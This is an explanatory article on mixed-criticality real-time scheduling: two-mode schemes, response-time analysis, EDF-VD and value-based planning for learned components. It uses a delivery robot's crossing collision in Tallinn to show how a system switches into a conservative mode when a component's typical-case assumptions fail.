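# Switching an AI system into a conservative mode when its typical-case assumptions fail

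## Two estimates for one component: the typical case and the worst case

A system in conservative mode relies only on pessimistic bounds on how its parts behave, and gives up some service in return. Many engineered systems normally run on the looser assumption that each part behaves as it usually does, and switch to a conservative mode when that assumption fails. Researchers in real-time scheduling, the branch of computer science that deals with finishing computations on time, have studied an exact version of this arrangement since 2007 under the name of mixed-criticality systems. The arrangement is attractive for AI because there is usually plenty of evidence about the typical behaviour of a learned component (a part trained on data, such as a neural network) but very little about its worst-case behaviour.

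### A delivery robot at a crossing

Starship Technologies operates small robots that carry food and parcels along pavements and across streets. The robots had completed over 9 million deliveries in seven countries, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Their vision depends partly on neural networks, but they have little computing power on board. Starship's engineers explain in The Robot Report that a cheap battery-powered robot cannot carry the strongest graphics cards.

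At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, one of these robots entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell; the transport company counted up to nine injured. These details come from The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. "Exceptional situations do occur," the company's head of operations said, as quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

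Nine million deliveries are good evidence about the typical case but poor evidence about a particular junction after dark with a bright panel next to the traffic lights.

A simplified example is a robot with two parts. A vision network decides when the light is green, and a stopping routine brakes when a distance sensor detects something close. An engineer can bound the stopping time and distance by hand. Serve Robotics, another operator, designs its robots to slow at roughly 0.5g (4.9 metres per second squared), according to its *Serve robot safety standards*. At that rate, a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second stops in about 0.3 seconds and 23 centimetres. Nobody can do the same calculation for the network, and the only bound that plainly holds for every image is that the network may report green when the light is red.

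If a designer plans only for that worst case, the robot has to disregard the network at every crossing. It then waits for a human operator each time or never crosses at all, and millions of correct readings go unused. But a robot designed only for the typical case will eventually roll out in front of a bus. The solution is to keep two estimates. The typical-case estimate usually comes from measurement and holds in all but rare, abnormal runs. The guaranteed bound is more pessimistic and is meant to hold in every run.

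### Tasks, deadlines and execution times

Scheduling theory can give exact results because it deals with only one aspect of a component's behaviour, the time its code takes to run. A task is a piece of work that a program repeats, and each repetition is a job. A task's period is the shortest time between the start of one job and the next. The deadline is the time by which a job must finish. The worst-case execution time is the most processor time that any job of the task can need. Tasks that share a processor may each have a priority, in which case the processor always runs the waiting task with the highest priority, interrupting a lower-priority task if necessary. Processor utilisation is the share of the processor's time that the tasks take up, calculated by dividing each task's execution time by its period and adding the results.

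Suppose a robot's stopping routine runs every 50 milliseconds and never takes more than 10 in tests, so it needs 20% of the processor's time. Image processing takes 60 milliseconds out of every 100, or 60%, so both fit with a fifth of the time to spare. Now suppose a stricter analysis cannot rule out the stopping routine taking 25 milliseconds. Reserving that much time raises its share to 50% and the total to 110%, which is more than the processor can handle in any order. The designer must buy a faster processor or remove a function, even though the existing processor would normally be idle a fifth of the time.

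Gaps of this size, and far larger ones, are realistic. Manufacturers build modern processors to be fast on average, with caches that hold recently used data and circuits that guess which instruction comes next. In *The Modeling and Analysis of Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Baruah (2014) gives the example of adding two numbers and storing the result. This takes between 3 and 321 clock cycles on a Motorola PowerPC 755, depending on what else has been going on, but always took exactly 20 on the older Motorola 68K. A program on predictable hardware has a single true worst-case time, but Burns and Davis (2022) point out in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, their long-running review of the field, that it usually can't be known with complete certainty. The uncertainty is mainly in the engineers' knowledge and much less in the machine, so every "worst-case execution time" used in practice is an estimate.

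### Vestal's observation

If a bound on execution time is an estimate, it can differ with its purpose. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) starts from the conjecture that the more confidence one needs in a time bound, the larger that bound tends to be in practice. Vestal worked on avionics at Honeywell. The avionics software standard DO-178B ranks functions from level A, whose failure might destroy the aircraft, down to level D, whose failure is at worst an inconvenience. A function's rank is its criticality, the level of assurance against failure that it requires. Criticality is distinct from importance, which is how much is lost if the function stops in mid-flight. For a low level, engineers might use the longest time seen in tests of normal operation. For a higher level they might build tests to provoke long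 runs, and for the highest they might trace the paths through the code and count instruction cycles. The same code thus has several execution-time estimates, one for each level, with $C(A) \ge C(B) \ge C(C) \ge C(D)$.

Vestal proposed checking each task's deadline using the estimates for that task's own level. A level D task then has to meet its deadline only if every task keeps to its level D estimate.

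*Towards the design of certifiable mixed-criticality systems* (Baruah, Li and Stougie, 2010) gives a small example of how using two estimates can save processor capacity. A surveillance drone has one job that keeps it flying and one that serves its mission, say by processing images. Both are ready to start at time 0 and must finish by time 10. The aviation authority's methods give the flight job 6 units of time, and the mission job needs 5, which makes 11. But the drone's owner, who sets the standard for the mission, would measure the same flight code and estimate 3. If the flight job runs first, the authority is satisfied because that job finishes by time 6, and the mission job is not its concern. The owner is satisfied too, because by the owner's estimate the flight job finishes by time 3 and the mission job by time 8. If the flight job does need all 6 units and the mission job all 5, the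 mission job will finish late, a risk that both accepted in advance.

Vestal tested the idea on workloads from three production avionics systems. For each task, the engineers had the longest measured execution time and a larger time budget, which the operating system enforced.

| Avionics workload | Utilisation by measured times | Utilisation by enforced budgets | Average excess of budget over measurement | Gain in room for extra work |
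|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 93% | 21.4% | 11% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 93.1% | 33.9% | 59% |

The last column shows how much all execution times could grow together before a task missed its deadline, under conventional analysis and under the best of Vestal's methods. For the second and third workloads, most of the gain over conventional analysis also required cutting long, critical tasks into short slices so they could run at high priority.

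The figures are solid evidence that budgets far exceed observed times, but weaker evidence for the conjecture itself. In the one workload that Vestal lists task by task, budgets exceeded measured times by 15% to 19% for the level A tasks, 53% for the single level C task, and 0% to 48% for the level D tasks, so the margin did not rise steadily with criticality. More intensive testing at level A may already have raised the measured times, since Honeywell staff told Vestal that testing effort grew with the level. The data cannot settle the question, because they contain only one measurement and one budget per task and never assess the same code at all four levels. Vestal called the results suggestive but not conclusive. Burns and Davis add that a larger estimate may not always deserve more confidence, and that it would be hard to quantify the confidence gained from raising every estimate by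 10%.

### From two estimates to two modes

Vestal's scheme has no mode switch. The two modes came later, once researchers added timers that track how long each job has been running. The version that most later work builds on dates from 2011, and Burns and Davis describe it roughly as follows. The system starts in normal mode, which the scheduling papers call LO mode. As long as every job finishes within its typical-case estimate, every task meets its deadline. If a job runs for its full typical-case estimate without finishing, the system immediately switches to conservative mode, or HI mode. It then drops the low-criticality tasks and lets the high-criticality tasks run up to their guaranteed bounds.

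In the robot, this would happen when the stopping routine had run for 10 milliseconds without finishing. Image processing would stop, and the routine could take its full 25 milliseconds. It is harder to determine whether every deadline is also met during the switch between modes, and doing so requires response-time formulas.

This rule has produced a large literature, and its mathematics is much better developed than its record in deployed systems. The fourteenth and final edition of Burns and Davis's review, *Mixed Criticality Systems* (2026), covers work to the end of 2025. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) applies the rule to current AI hardware, with the same two modes, and renames the lower figure the "expected execution time". Deployed software uses simpler methods. Open-source embedded hypervisors, which are programs that let several operating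 systems share one computer, keep functions of different criticality apart with fixed processor assignments, time windows and priorities, according to *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026).

To apply the scheme to a learned component, a designer needs equivalents of the envelope, monitor and trigger used in scheduling. The envelope is the set of inputs, conditions and behaviours for which the designer assumes that the typical-case estimate holds. For the stopping routine, it is runs of up to 10 milliseconds. For the vision network, it might be daylight or ordinary street lighting, with clean lenses and signals of a familiar layout. The monitor is the mechanism that watches the component, and the trigger is the observed event that starts the change of mode. In scheduling, the monitor is a timer and the trigger is its expiry, so the system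 catches every overrun as it begins, but a timer cannot detect that a network has mistaken a red signal for a green one.

Some other monitor has to do that work, and it will be less exact. Avride, which also makes delivery robots, describes one candidate in The Robot Report. It is a large vision-language model that runs in the cloud and checks the whole scene for context that the small onboard networks miss, such as a firefighter on the pavement, which suggests that something unusual is happening.

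The fallback is the simpler or better-assured component that takes over in conservative mode. In the scheduling model, a high-criticality task that overruns its estimate keeps running, and the other tasks make room for it. The robot differs because its vision network must give up control when it leaves its envelope, and another component has to steer. The best-known design for such a handover is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one.

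### What kind of mode this is

Systems change modes for many reasons, most of them harmless. Burns, in *System Mode Changes*, sorts modes into three types, with examples from cars. Normal modes are planned phases that the system enters regularly, as when a driver turns on cruise control. Exceptional modes are planned responses to rare events. For instance, a car that senses an imminent crash closes its windows, tightens the seat belts and readies the brakes. Degraded modes follow errors, and a familiar example is "limp home" after an engine sensor fails. In a degraded mode, the system drops some of its work to protect safety and minimum function. Its designers may not know in advance every error that could trigger this mode. Burns classes the change from normal to conservative mode as degraded because exceeding a job's typical-case estimate counts as a fault, even if the job stays within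 its guaranteed bound.

A planned change of phase is therefore different from a switch into conservative mode, even if it alters what the robot does. Rolling off the pavement onto a crossing calls for different software settings, but nothing has gone wrong. The two kinds of change can also coincide, as when a robot loses track of the traffic signals halfway across. Burns uses the example of a car with standby, speed-control and collision-avoidance phases to show that the designer must check the phases under both sets of time estimates, as well as the transitions between phases.

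That position also shows how a conservative mode differs from a shutdown. A robot that cut its motors halfway across would still be in front of the bus, whereas in conservative mode it would keep the functions it needs to get off the road. Tallinn Transport alleges that the robot fled the scene. Starship replies that, according to its telemetry, the robot was at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. If Starship is right, moving was a better response than stopping in the road.

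Burns mentions the hot standby, a second task that is already running and takes over when the first one fails. If the standby is an identical copy, it preserves the full service when a chip burns out. But it doesn't protect against a network's mistakes, because two copies given the same camera image will misread the same light. A fallback for a learned component therefore has to work differently from the component it replaces, and it will usually do less.

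In the standard scheduling model, the system never leaves conservative mode on its own, so someone has to restart it. Later models let the system return to normal mode, and Burns classes that return as an exceptional change, one that is planned for but may never be needed.

After the collision, Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This was a kind of conservative mode that people applied to a whole fleet, and it roughly answered the four questions facing the designer of an automatic one. The first is what the system should detect. Starship reacted to a collision, but a monitor ought to react to something earlier. The second is what the system should give up. Avoiding one junction loses little business, but avoiding all crossings after dark would lose a large part of a winter's business in Estonia. The third is how fast the system must switch if the robot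 is about to leave the kerb. The fourth is what evidence it should need before it returns to normal mode when conditions look ordinary again.

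## What scheduling theory guarantees when a system changes mode

A switch into conservative mode is useful only if the critical tasks still meet their deadlines when the switch comes at the worst possible moment. Adaptive mixed criticality, the 2011 version of the two-mode scheme, lets an engineer check this before the system runs. *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, by Baruah, Burns and Davis, gives the scheme's run-time rule and formulas for each task's longest possible delay.

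### The run-time rule

The scheme runs on a single processor, and every task has a fixed priority. Priority need not follow criticality, so a low-criticality task with a short deadline may interrupt a high-criticality task with a long one. The scheduler starts in normal mode and switches to conservative mode as soon as the running job uses up its typical-case estimate without signalling that it has finished. From then on, the scheduler runs only high-criticality jobs, which keep their old priorities. Baruah and colleagues mention a possible rule for returning to normal mode but do not analyse it.

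In *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, Bate, Burns and Davis (2022) state two requirements for the scheme. If every job stays within its typical-case estimate, every job must meet its deadline. If a high-criticality job reaches its estimate without finishing, only the high-criticality tasks must meet their deadlines. The proof has to cover normal mode, conservative mode and jobs that are under way when the system switches.

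### Response times in each mode and during the change

A task's response time is the longest time that can pass between the arrival of one of its jobs and that job's completion. The task is safe if its response time is no longer than its deadline. For task $i$, let $C_i(LO)$ be the typical-case estimate, $C_i(HI)$ the guaranteed bound and $T_i$ the period. In normal mode, the response time is

$$R_i^{LO} = C_i(LO) + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i^{LO}}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(LO)$$

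Here $hp(i)$ is the set of tasks with higher priority than task $i$. The job needs $C_i(LO)$ for its own execution and must also wait for any higher-priority jobs, a delay researchers call "interference". The brackets mean rounding up, so $\lceil R_i^{LO}/T_j \rceil$ is the largest number of jobs that task $j$ can release during the response time. Because the response time appears on both sides of the equation, engineers find it by repeated substitution. They start with the job's own execution time, calculate the right-hand side, substitute the result back in, and repeat until it stops changing.

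Once the system has settled into conservative mode, only high-criticality tasks remain, and each may need its guaranteed bound:

$$R_i^{HI} = C_i(HI) + \sum_{j \in hpH(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i^{HI}}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(HI)$$

The set $hpH(i)$ contains the high-criticality tasks with higher priority than task $i$.

A job that is under way at the switch fits neither formula. It may have waited behind low-criticality work, as in normal mode, and may then need its full guaranteed bound, as in conservative mode. Its response time has an extra term:

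$$R_i^{*} = C_i(HI) + \sum_{j \in hpH(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i^{*}}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(HI) + \sum_{k \in hpL(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i^{LO}}{T_k} \right\rceil C_k(LO)$$

The last sum is the interference from shed tasks that ran before the switch. Here $hpL(i)$ is the set of low-criticality tasks with higher priority than task $i$. The scheduler stops these tasks when it changes mode, but it cannot recover the time they have already used.

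The sum includes arrivals of low-criticality tasks only up to $R_i^{LO}$, the response time in normal mode. If no job has overrun by then, the job of task $i$ has finished, and a later switch cannot affect it. If some job has overrun, the system has already switched and no new low-criticality work can start.

### Two tasks on one processor

Suppose task A has low criticality but higher priority, and needs 2 units of time every 5. Task B has high criticality and typically needs 2 units every 10, but might need 7. Each job must finish by the end of its period. If both tasks take their maximum, they need 2/5 + 7/10 = 1.1 times the processor's capacity, so no scheduling policy can guarantee that both meet their deadlines.

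Let both tasks arrive at time 0. A runs until time 2, and B runs from 2 to 4. In a typical run B finishes at time 4, so its normal-mode response time is 4. If B has not finished by then, its timer expires and the system switches modes. A's next job, due to arrive at time 5, never runs. B has the processor to itself for the 5 more units it may need, so it finishes by time 9. The formula gives the same answer: $7 + \lceil 4/5 \rceil \times 2 = 9$. Without the switch, A's later jobs could delay B until time 13.

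If B's maximum rises to 9, normal mode is unaffected because the typical-case estimates have not changed. In conservative mode, B runs alone and takes 9 units, which is within its deadline of 10. Each mode passes when checked separately. But a B job that reaches its estimate at time 4 still needs 7 more units, so it finishes at time 11, one unit late.

Burns and Davis note that earlier research on mode changes had already found that a system can meet every deadline in each of its modes and still miss one during the change. In the example, the scheduler cannot save the job after time 4, because B already has the whole processor and there is no other work left to drop.

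Giving B the higher priority fixes the system. B then runs from time 0, and its timer expires at time 2. B needs 7 more units and finishes at time 9. In a typical run, A waits for B and finishes at time 4, within its deadline of 5.

| B's maximum and the priority order | A in normal mode (deadline 5) | B in normal mode (deadline 10) | B in conservative mode | B during the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
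| 7, A first | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 9, A first | 2 | 4 | 9 | **11** |
| 9, B first | 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The usual rule for fixed priorities puts the task with the shorter deadline first, so it would have put A first. Vestal had shown that this rule is not always best when tasks have several time estimates. Baruah and colleagues therefore look for a task that can safely take the lowest priority, assign it that priority, and repeat the search with the remaining tasks. Here B fails the check for the lowest priority and A passes, so A takes it. For $n$ tasks, the search needs at most $2n-1$ checks.

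### Reserving room before the trigger

The arithmetic behind the failure is simple. Burns and Jones (2022), in *An Approach to Formally Specifying the Behaviour of Mixed-Criticality Systems*, treat each mode as a contract, with conditions that the scheduler relies on and conditions that it guarantees in return. In conservative mode, the scheduler must guarantee for every unfinished high-criticality job that

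$$t + (C(HI) - e) \le d$$

where $t$ is the current time, $e$ is the processor time the job has already had, and $d$ is its deadline. At the switch in the original example, the left-hand side is 4 + (7 − 2) = 9. With a maximum of 9, it is 4 + (9 − 2) = 11, and the contract is impossible to honour from its first moment. With B first, the switch comes at time 2, and the sum is 2 + (9 − 2) = 9.

Burns and Jones argue that designers should prove that the guarantees of the old mode ensure whatever the next mode requires. Room for the fallback therefore has to exist before the trigger, so normal mode must keep it free even though B almost never uses it. Similarly, the delivery robot that needs 23 centimetres to stop must keep at least that much clear space ahead while its vision network still seems to be working normally.

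The reserve can delay A, because putting B first means that A may finish as late as time 4 instead of by time 2. If A's deadline were 3, neither order would work, and the designer would need a faster processor, a less demanding fallback or a lighter version of A.

### How close the bound comes to the truth

The formulas give a sufficient test, so passing it proves that every job will meet its deadline. A set of tasks that fails the test may still meet all its deadlines. According to Burns and Davis, the exact problem is strongly NP-hard even with two levels of criticality, so an efficient exact method that works for every large set of tasks is very unlikely to exist.

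An example from the 2011 paper shows how large the gap can be. A low-criticality task needs 1 unit of processor time every 2 units. One high-criticality task typically needs 1 unit every 10 but might need 5, and another always needs 20 every 100. For that last task, the formula gives a response time of 90 during the change. (Baruah and colleagues printed 85, which Burns and Davis later corrected.) A more laborious method, which calculates the response time for each moment at which the switch could matter and takes the worst, gives 59.

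They also traced some arrival patterns by hand. When all jobs arrive as early as possible, the long task finishes at time 50. Delaying one arrival by 4 units pushes the finish to 52, because more low-criticality work runs before the overrun is detected. Since delayed arrivals can make the task finish later, an exact test cannot check only the busiest pattern.

Bate and colleagues used some of this pessimism to delay the switch. The formula already accounts for low-criticality arrivals up to $R_i^{LO}$, so the scheduler can stay in normal mode until then. Suppose the original A and B are scheduled with A at higher priority and a maximum of 7 for B, and B arrives alone at time 0. If B is unfinished, the system switches at time 2 under the 2011 rule but at time 4 under the revised one. If A arrives at time 3, it still runs, and B still finishes by time 9. If B needs only 3 units and A does not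 arrive, B finishes at time 3 and the system never switches.

The revised rule also returns to normal mode sooner. In tests on 500 generated task sets with periods like those in cars and aircraft, it reduced the number of low-criticality jobs that the scheduler dropped or finished late to 2.5% of the number under the original rule. The guarantee for the critical tasks was the same.

### The 2011 comparison

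Baruah and colleagues also measured how often they could prove a workload safe under each scheduling method. They varied processor utilisation from 2.5% to 97.5%, calculated from the typical-case estimates, and generated 1,000 random task sets at each level. In the main experiment every set had 20 tasks. Each task had an even chance of being high-criticality, and its guaranteed bound was twice its typical-case estimate. Periods ranged from 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

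Assigning priority strictly by criticality performed worst, and the researchers reported that it did very badly. Vestal's original method, which has no run-time timers, was the next worst. A static scheme that stops each job at its own allowance but never sheds the other tasks did much better than Vestal's. Adaptive mixed criticality did significantly better than the static scheme even with the simple formula, and slightly better still with the more laborious method. It came close to a theoretical ceiling that no fixed-priority method can exceed. This ranking held when the researchers varied the number of tasks, the share of critical tasks and the ratio between the two estimates.

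The comparison is good evidence of the tests' relative strength on artificial workloads. However, it counts proofs, and nobody ran the tasks to see which jobs were late. It also leaves out the overhead of timers and switching. A designer can't use it to calculate how much processor capacity a particular robot or aircraft would save.

Strict criticality order performs poorly, which matters because it is the obvious way to protect critical work. Burns and Davis give an extreme case. A low-criticality job needs 1 unit of time and has a deadline of 2, while a high-criticality job needs $G$ units and has a deadline of $G + 1$. Running the small job first meets both deadlines. If the critical job runs first, the small one doesn't finish until time $G + 1$. Because $G$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed increase in processor speed will always make up for the poor order.

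### Shortened deadlines in EDF-VD

Other schedulers use deadlines instead of fixed priorities. Earliest deadline first (EDF) always runs the job with the nearest deadline. A critical task with a distant deadline is then at risk, because jobs with nearer deadlines run first and an overrun may show only when too little time is left. *The preemptive uniprocessor scheduling of mixed-criticality implicit-deadline sporadic task systems* (Baruah, Bonifaci and colleagues, 2012) analyses a remedy called EDF with virtual deadlines (EDF-VD).

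In normal mode, the scheduler gives each high-criticality job a virtual deadline earlier than its true one. The job tends to run sooner, so an overrun also shows up sooner. At the switch, the scheduler drops the low-criticality jobs and restores the true deadlines. The time between the two deadlines is the reserve.

All high-criticality deadlines shrink by the same factor $x$. Let $u_L$ be the utilisation of the low-criticality tasks. Let $u_H$ be the utilisation of the high-criticality tasks by their typical-case estimates, and $U_H$ their utilisation by their guaranteed bounds. EDF-VD sets

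$$x = \frac{u_H}{1 - u_L}$$

Squeezing the high-criticality work into a fraction $x$ of each period makes it weigh on the processor as if its utilisation were $u_H/x$. Normal mode works if $u_L + u_H/x$ is at most 1, and this value of $x$ is the smallest that satisfies the condition. The critical deadlines then hold in conservative mode and during the change if

$$x\,u_L + U_H \le 1$$

The term $x\,u_L$ allows for low-criticality work that ran before the switch, much like the last sum in the response-time formula.

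For A and B with a maximum of 7, $u_L$ is 0.4, $u_H$ is 0.2 and $U_H$ is 0.7. The factor is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so in normal mode B's deadline comes 3.3 units after its arrival. The second condition gives 0.83, so the pair passes. Any $x$ between one third and three quarters would work, and the authors suggest choosing a value inside such a range to leave some tolerance for irregular arrivals. With a maximum of 9, the condition gives 1.03 and the pair fails, although it meets its deadlines under fixed priorities with B first, so this test too is sufficient but not necessary.

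With EDF-VD, checking each mode separately is enough in one special case, when the high-criticality tasks normally need no processor time, like a standby that runs only when something has gone wrong. Then $u_H$ and $x$ are both zero, and the test passes whenever each mode fits on the processor by itself. This works because the system detects the need for the standby as soon as its job arrives and begins to run, with the whole period still ahead. A standby that starts halfway through its period has only half the period left, so it needs a reserve, as B does.

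### What a speed-up factor of 4/3 means

A speed-up factor compares a real scheduler with a hypothetical clairvoyant one that has advance information on whether any job will exceed its typical-case estimate. EDF-VD has a factor of 4/3, so it can handle any set of tasks that the clairvoyant scheduler can, given a processor 4/3 times as fast. Equivalently, EDF-VD can handle any set in which neither the normal-mode load nor the conservative-mode load exceeds 75% of the processor. The result applies when tasks have two levels of criticality and each task's deadline equals its period.

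Baruah and colleagues prove that no real scheduler can have a lower factor. In their example, a low-criticality task needs slightly more than 1 unit every 2. A high-criticality task has the same typical-case estimate but might need 3 units every 4. If both arrive together and the low-criticality job runs first, slightly less than 3 units remain for the high-criticality job, which may need all 3. If the high-criticality job runs first and turns out to be typical, less than 1 unit remains before the low-criticality job's deadline, and that job needs more than 1. The scheduler has to choose which job to run first before any overrun can appear. The load is exactly 75% in conservative mode and only slightly above that in normal mode, so the 75% limit cannot be raised.

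The factor therefore measures how much extra processor speed is needed, at most, to make up for not knowing in advance whether the system will change mode. Not every system needs a processor a third faster. The original A and B need no extra speed, since their loads are 60% in normal mode and 70% in conservative mode. EDF-VD can also handle every set of tasks that ordinary EDF can handle with full worst-case reservations, so designers lose no provable capacity by adopting it.

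### What the proofs assume

The guarantees depend on exact time monitoring. Baruah and colleagues assume that the system switches at the moment a job reaches its typical-case estimate. In the original A and B timeline, B would still finish at time 10 if the switch came 2 units late. With any longer delay, A's second job would take so much time that B would be late.

The shared monitoring software also has to meet the standard of the most critical task on the processor. This is demanding for AI systems, because a monitor that is itself a learned component may be impossible to verify to that standard.

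The proofs also need sound upper bounds. In the EDF-VD paper, a job that runs past its guaranteed bound shows "erroneous behavior", and the theorems do not apply. Bate and colleagues assume that the operating system aborts such a job. This protects the other tasks but leaves the critical function unfinished. The periods must also be sound, because a task that arrives more often than its period allows causes more interference than the formulas account for. For a learned component, somebody first has to find a guaranteed bound on its errors that is tight enough to be useful.

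Tasks must be independent, meaning they share only the processor. If the scheduler stops a low-criticality task that has locked shared data, a high-criticality task may wait for that data indefinitely. Burns and Davis describe a proposal that adds an intermediate mode in which a low-criticality task may keep running while it holds such a lock.

Independence in this sense allows the overruns to be statistically dependent. The formula for the mode change counts every higher-priority critical task at its full guaranteed bound, so it covers the case where all of them overrun together. This is an advantage over a safety case that multiplies small failure probabilities.

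Finally, the basic analysis treats the switch as instant, but a real scheduler needs time to stop tasks and change its records. EDF-VD shortens this delay by maintaining a second queue throughout normal mode, with the high-criticality jobs already sorted by their true deadlines. At the switch, the scheduler starts using that queue. Later work has added such overheads to the fixed-priority analysis, including for an aircraft engine controller.

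### A mode change that should almost never happen

Burns and Davis argue that a high-integrity system should stay in normal mode for its entire life, and that the change to conservative mode is only a theoretical possibility that the analysis uses. For this reason, they consider systems engineers' objection to abandoning every low-criticality task after one overrun at least partly misplaced.

On this view, the mode change is mainly a tool for verification. As with the surveillance drone, it lets one processor satisfy both the certification authority and the designer. The authority gets proof that B meets its deadline even if B needs 7 units. The designer, who is confident that B will never need more than 2, can still include A, which in practice will run every time. The benefit comes at design time, and if the system never switches modes, it hardly matters what would happen to A after a switch.

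The defence is sound within limits. Baruah, Burns and Davis restricted the 2011 paper to verification before use, so it is unfair to fault the scheme for failing at anything else. But the argument depends on typical-case estimates that almost never fail. Burns and Davis concede that mode changes may actually occur in less critical applications, such as those in cars. They now distinguish verification from survivability, which concerns how well all the functions perform once faults occur.

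Learned components are also likely to need survivability, because a fleet that makes millions of deliveries will meet many situations as unusual as the crossing in Tallinn. If a robot changes mode every winter evening, its designers can't treat the work it drops as a detail of the proof.

### How much of this runs in practice

According to Burns and Jones, commercial general-purpose real-time operating systems lack the support that the more advanced schemes need, so a developer who wants them has to write a special scheduler as part of the application. Bate and colleagues report, however, that the avionics industry is adopting adaptive mixed criticality schemes and considers the simple formula good enough for industrial use.

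In November 2026, *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* reported that none of the ten scheduling policies it examined in Bao, Xen, ACRN and Xvisor performs the kind of mode change that grew out of Vestal's model. None of them records how critical a virtual machine (a guest operating system with its programs) is, either. The survey selected the four hypervisors from 24 candidates and used their source code as it stood on 20 October. It excluded closed-source products, so it doesn't conflict with the report from avionics. An operating system inside one of the virtual machines could also apply the rule to its own tasks.

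The survey modelled an overrun under the nine policies that let virtual machines share a processor. A real-time virtual machine that normally needs 3 milliseconds of processor time needed 8. Under four policies, the overrun delayed another machine that was waiting to handle an input by the full 5 milliseconds. Two policies partially limited the delay, and three contained it.

Containment here is nearly the opposite of adaptive mixed criticality. Under Xen's fixed time-table policy, for instance, a real-time machine that overruns is held to its 4-millisecond window and misses its deadlines, while the other machines run undisturbed. Under the 2011 rule, the less critical tasks would stop to let it finish. To get the same assurance from a fixed time table, an integrator has to reserve the full 8 milliseconds in every cycle, which Vestal's two estimates were meant to avoid.

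## Applying typical-case and worst-case estimates to learned components

Execution time is rarely the main uncertainty with a neural network. Many networks put every input through the same fixed layers of arithmetic, so a picture of a confusing junction takes about as long to process as a picture of a clear one, but the quality of the output varies. *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) therefore applies typical-case and worst-case estimates to the quality of a component's output instead of its execution time.

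### Value in place of running time

The model covers a computation that runs in a fixed series of stages. Each stage has several alternative implementations, some learned and some conventional, and the system runs exactly one of them. Each run of a stage yields a value that measures how much it contributed to the goal. The computation is correct, and therefore safe, if the sum of these values reaches a target $V$. After each stage, the system can measure the value obtained so far and use it to choose the next implementation.

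Suppose a delivery robot must narrow the uncertainty in its position by 10 centimetres before leaving the kerb. It uses its camera in the first stage and its distance sensors in the second. The value of a stage is the number of centimetres by which it reduces the uncertainty.

Three numbers describe option $j$ of stage $i$. The guaranteed value $v_{ij}$ is the least the option yields in any run. The typical value $v^T_{ij}$ is the least it yields in all but pathological runs, so it is a lower bound, not an average. The duration $c_{ij}$ is the longest time the option takes. Agrawal and colleagues suggest finding the guaranteed value by rigorous analysis under pessimistic assumptions, and the typical value by testing under a wide range of ordinary conditions and taking the smallest result.

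The planner has to reach the target in every run. Among the plans that do so, it looks for the one that takes the least time in typical runs. The paper's worked example has a target of 10 and these options:

| Stage | Option | Guaranteed value | Typical value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| 1 | Quick | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | Slow | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| 2 | Medium | 4 | 4 | 20 |
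| 2 | Quick | 3 | 6 | 10 |

### The safety check and the planning table

Before each stage, the system checks which options are safe. Let $V'$ be the value still missing, and let $\Delta_{i+1}$ be the most that the later stages can guarantee, which is the sum of the largest guaranteed value in each. Option $j$ is safe if and only if

$$v_{ij} + \Delta_{i+1} \ge V'$$

If an option yields only its guaranteed value, the later stages must still be able to make up the difference. In the example, the second stage can guarantee 7, so the slow first option passes with 6 + 7 = 13 and the quick one passes with 4 + 7 = 11. Nothing follows the second stage, so an option there must guarantee everything still missing.

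This condition requires the guarantees still available to cover the value still missing. It is the same kind of condition as the contract that Burns and Jones wrote for conservative mode, which required the time left before a deadline to cover the most work that a job might still need. Both keep a reserve before anything has gone wrong. If even the best guarantees of all the stages together fall short of $V$, no plan is safe, and the designer learns this before the system runs.

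The planner then fills in a table. The entry $T[i,v]$ is the shortest time in which the system can obtain a value of at least $v$ from stage $i$ onwards, if every stage behaves typically. Once the last stage is over, the entry is zero if nothing is missing and infinite otherwise. For the earlier stages,

$$T[i,v] = \min_{j\,:\,v_{ij}+\Delta_{i+1}\ge v} \left\{ c_{ij} + T[i+1,\; v - v^T_{ij}] \right\}$$

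where a remainder below zero counts as zero. The guaranteed values determine which options the planner may consider, and the typical values determine how much it expects to have left to do. Putting $v_{ij}$ in place of $v^T_{ij}$ inside the braces gives a second table, $W$, which minimises the time in the worst case. The planning problem is NP-hard, but the work of filling a table grows only with the number of stages times the number of options times the target, so it is manageable for modest targets. All of it happens in advance. At run time the system just looks up its next option.

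In the worst case, the slow first option yields 6 and leaves 4 to find. The medium second option guarantees those 4, for a total of 50 time units. The quick first option might yield only 4, leaving 6 to find, which would require the slow second option and bring the total to 60. The worst-case plan therefore starts with the slow option and takes at most 50 time units.

In typical runs the order reverses, and starting with the quick option takes less time. The slow first option yields 7, so the quick second option is enough, and the total time is 40. The quick first option yields 6, leaving 4 needed to reach 10. The quick second option normally yields 6 but guarantees only 3, so it fails the check and the system has to use the medium one. The total time is still only 30, so the typical-case plan starts with the quick option. If that option yields only 4, the system switches to the slow second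 option, and the total time is 60. The total value reaches 10 in every case.

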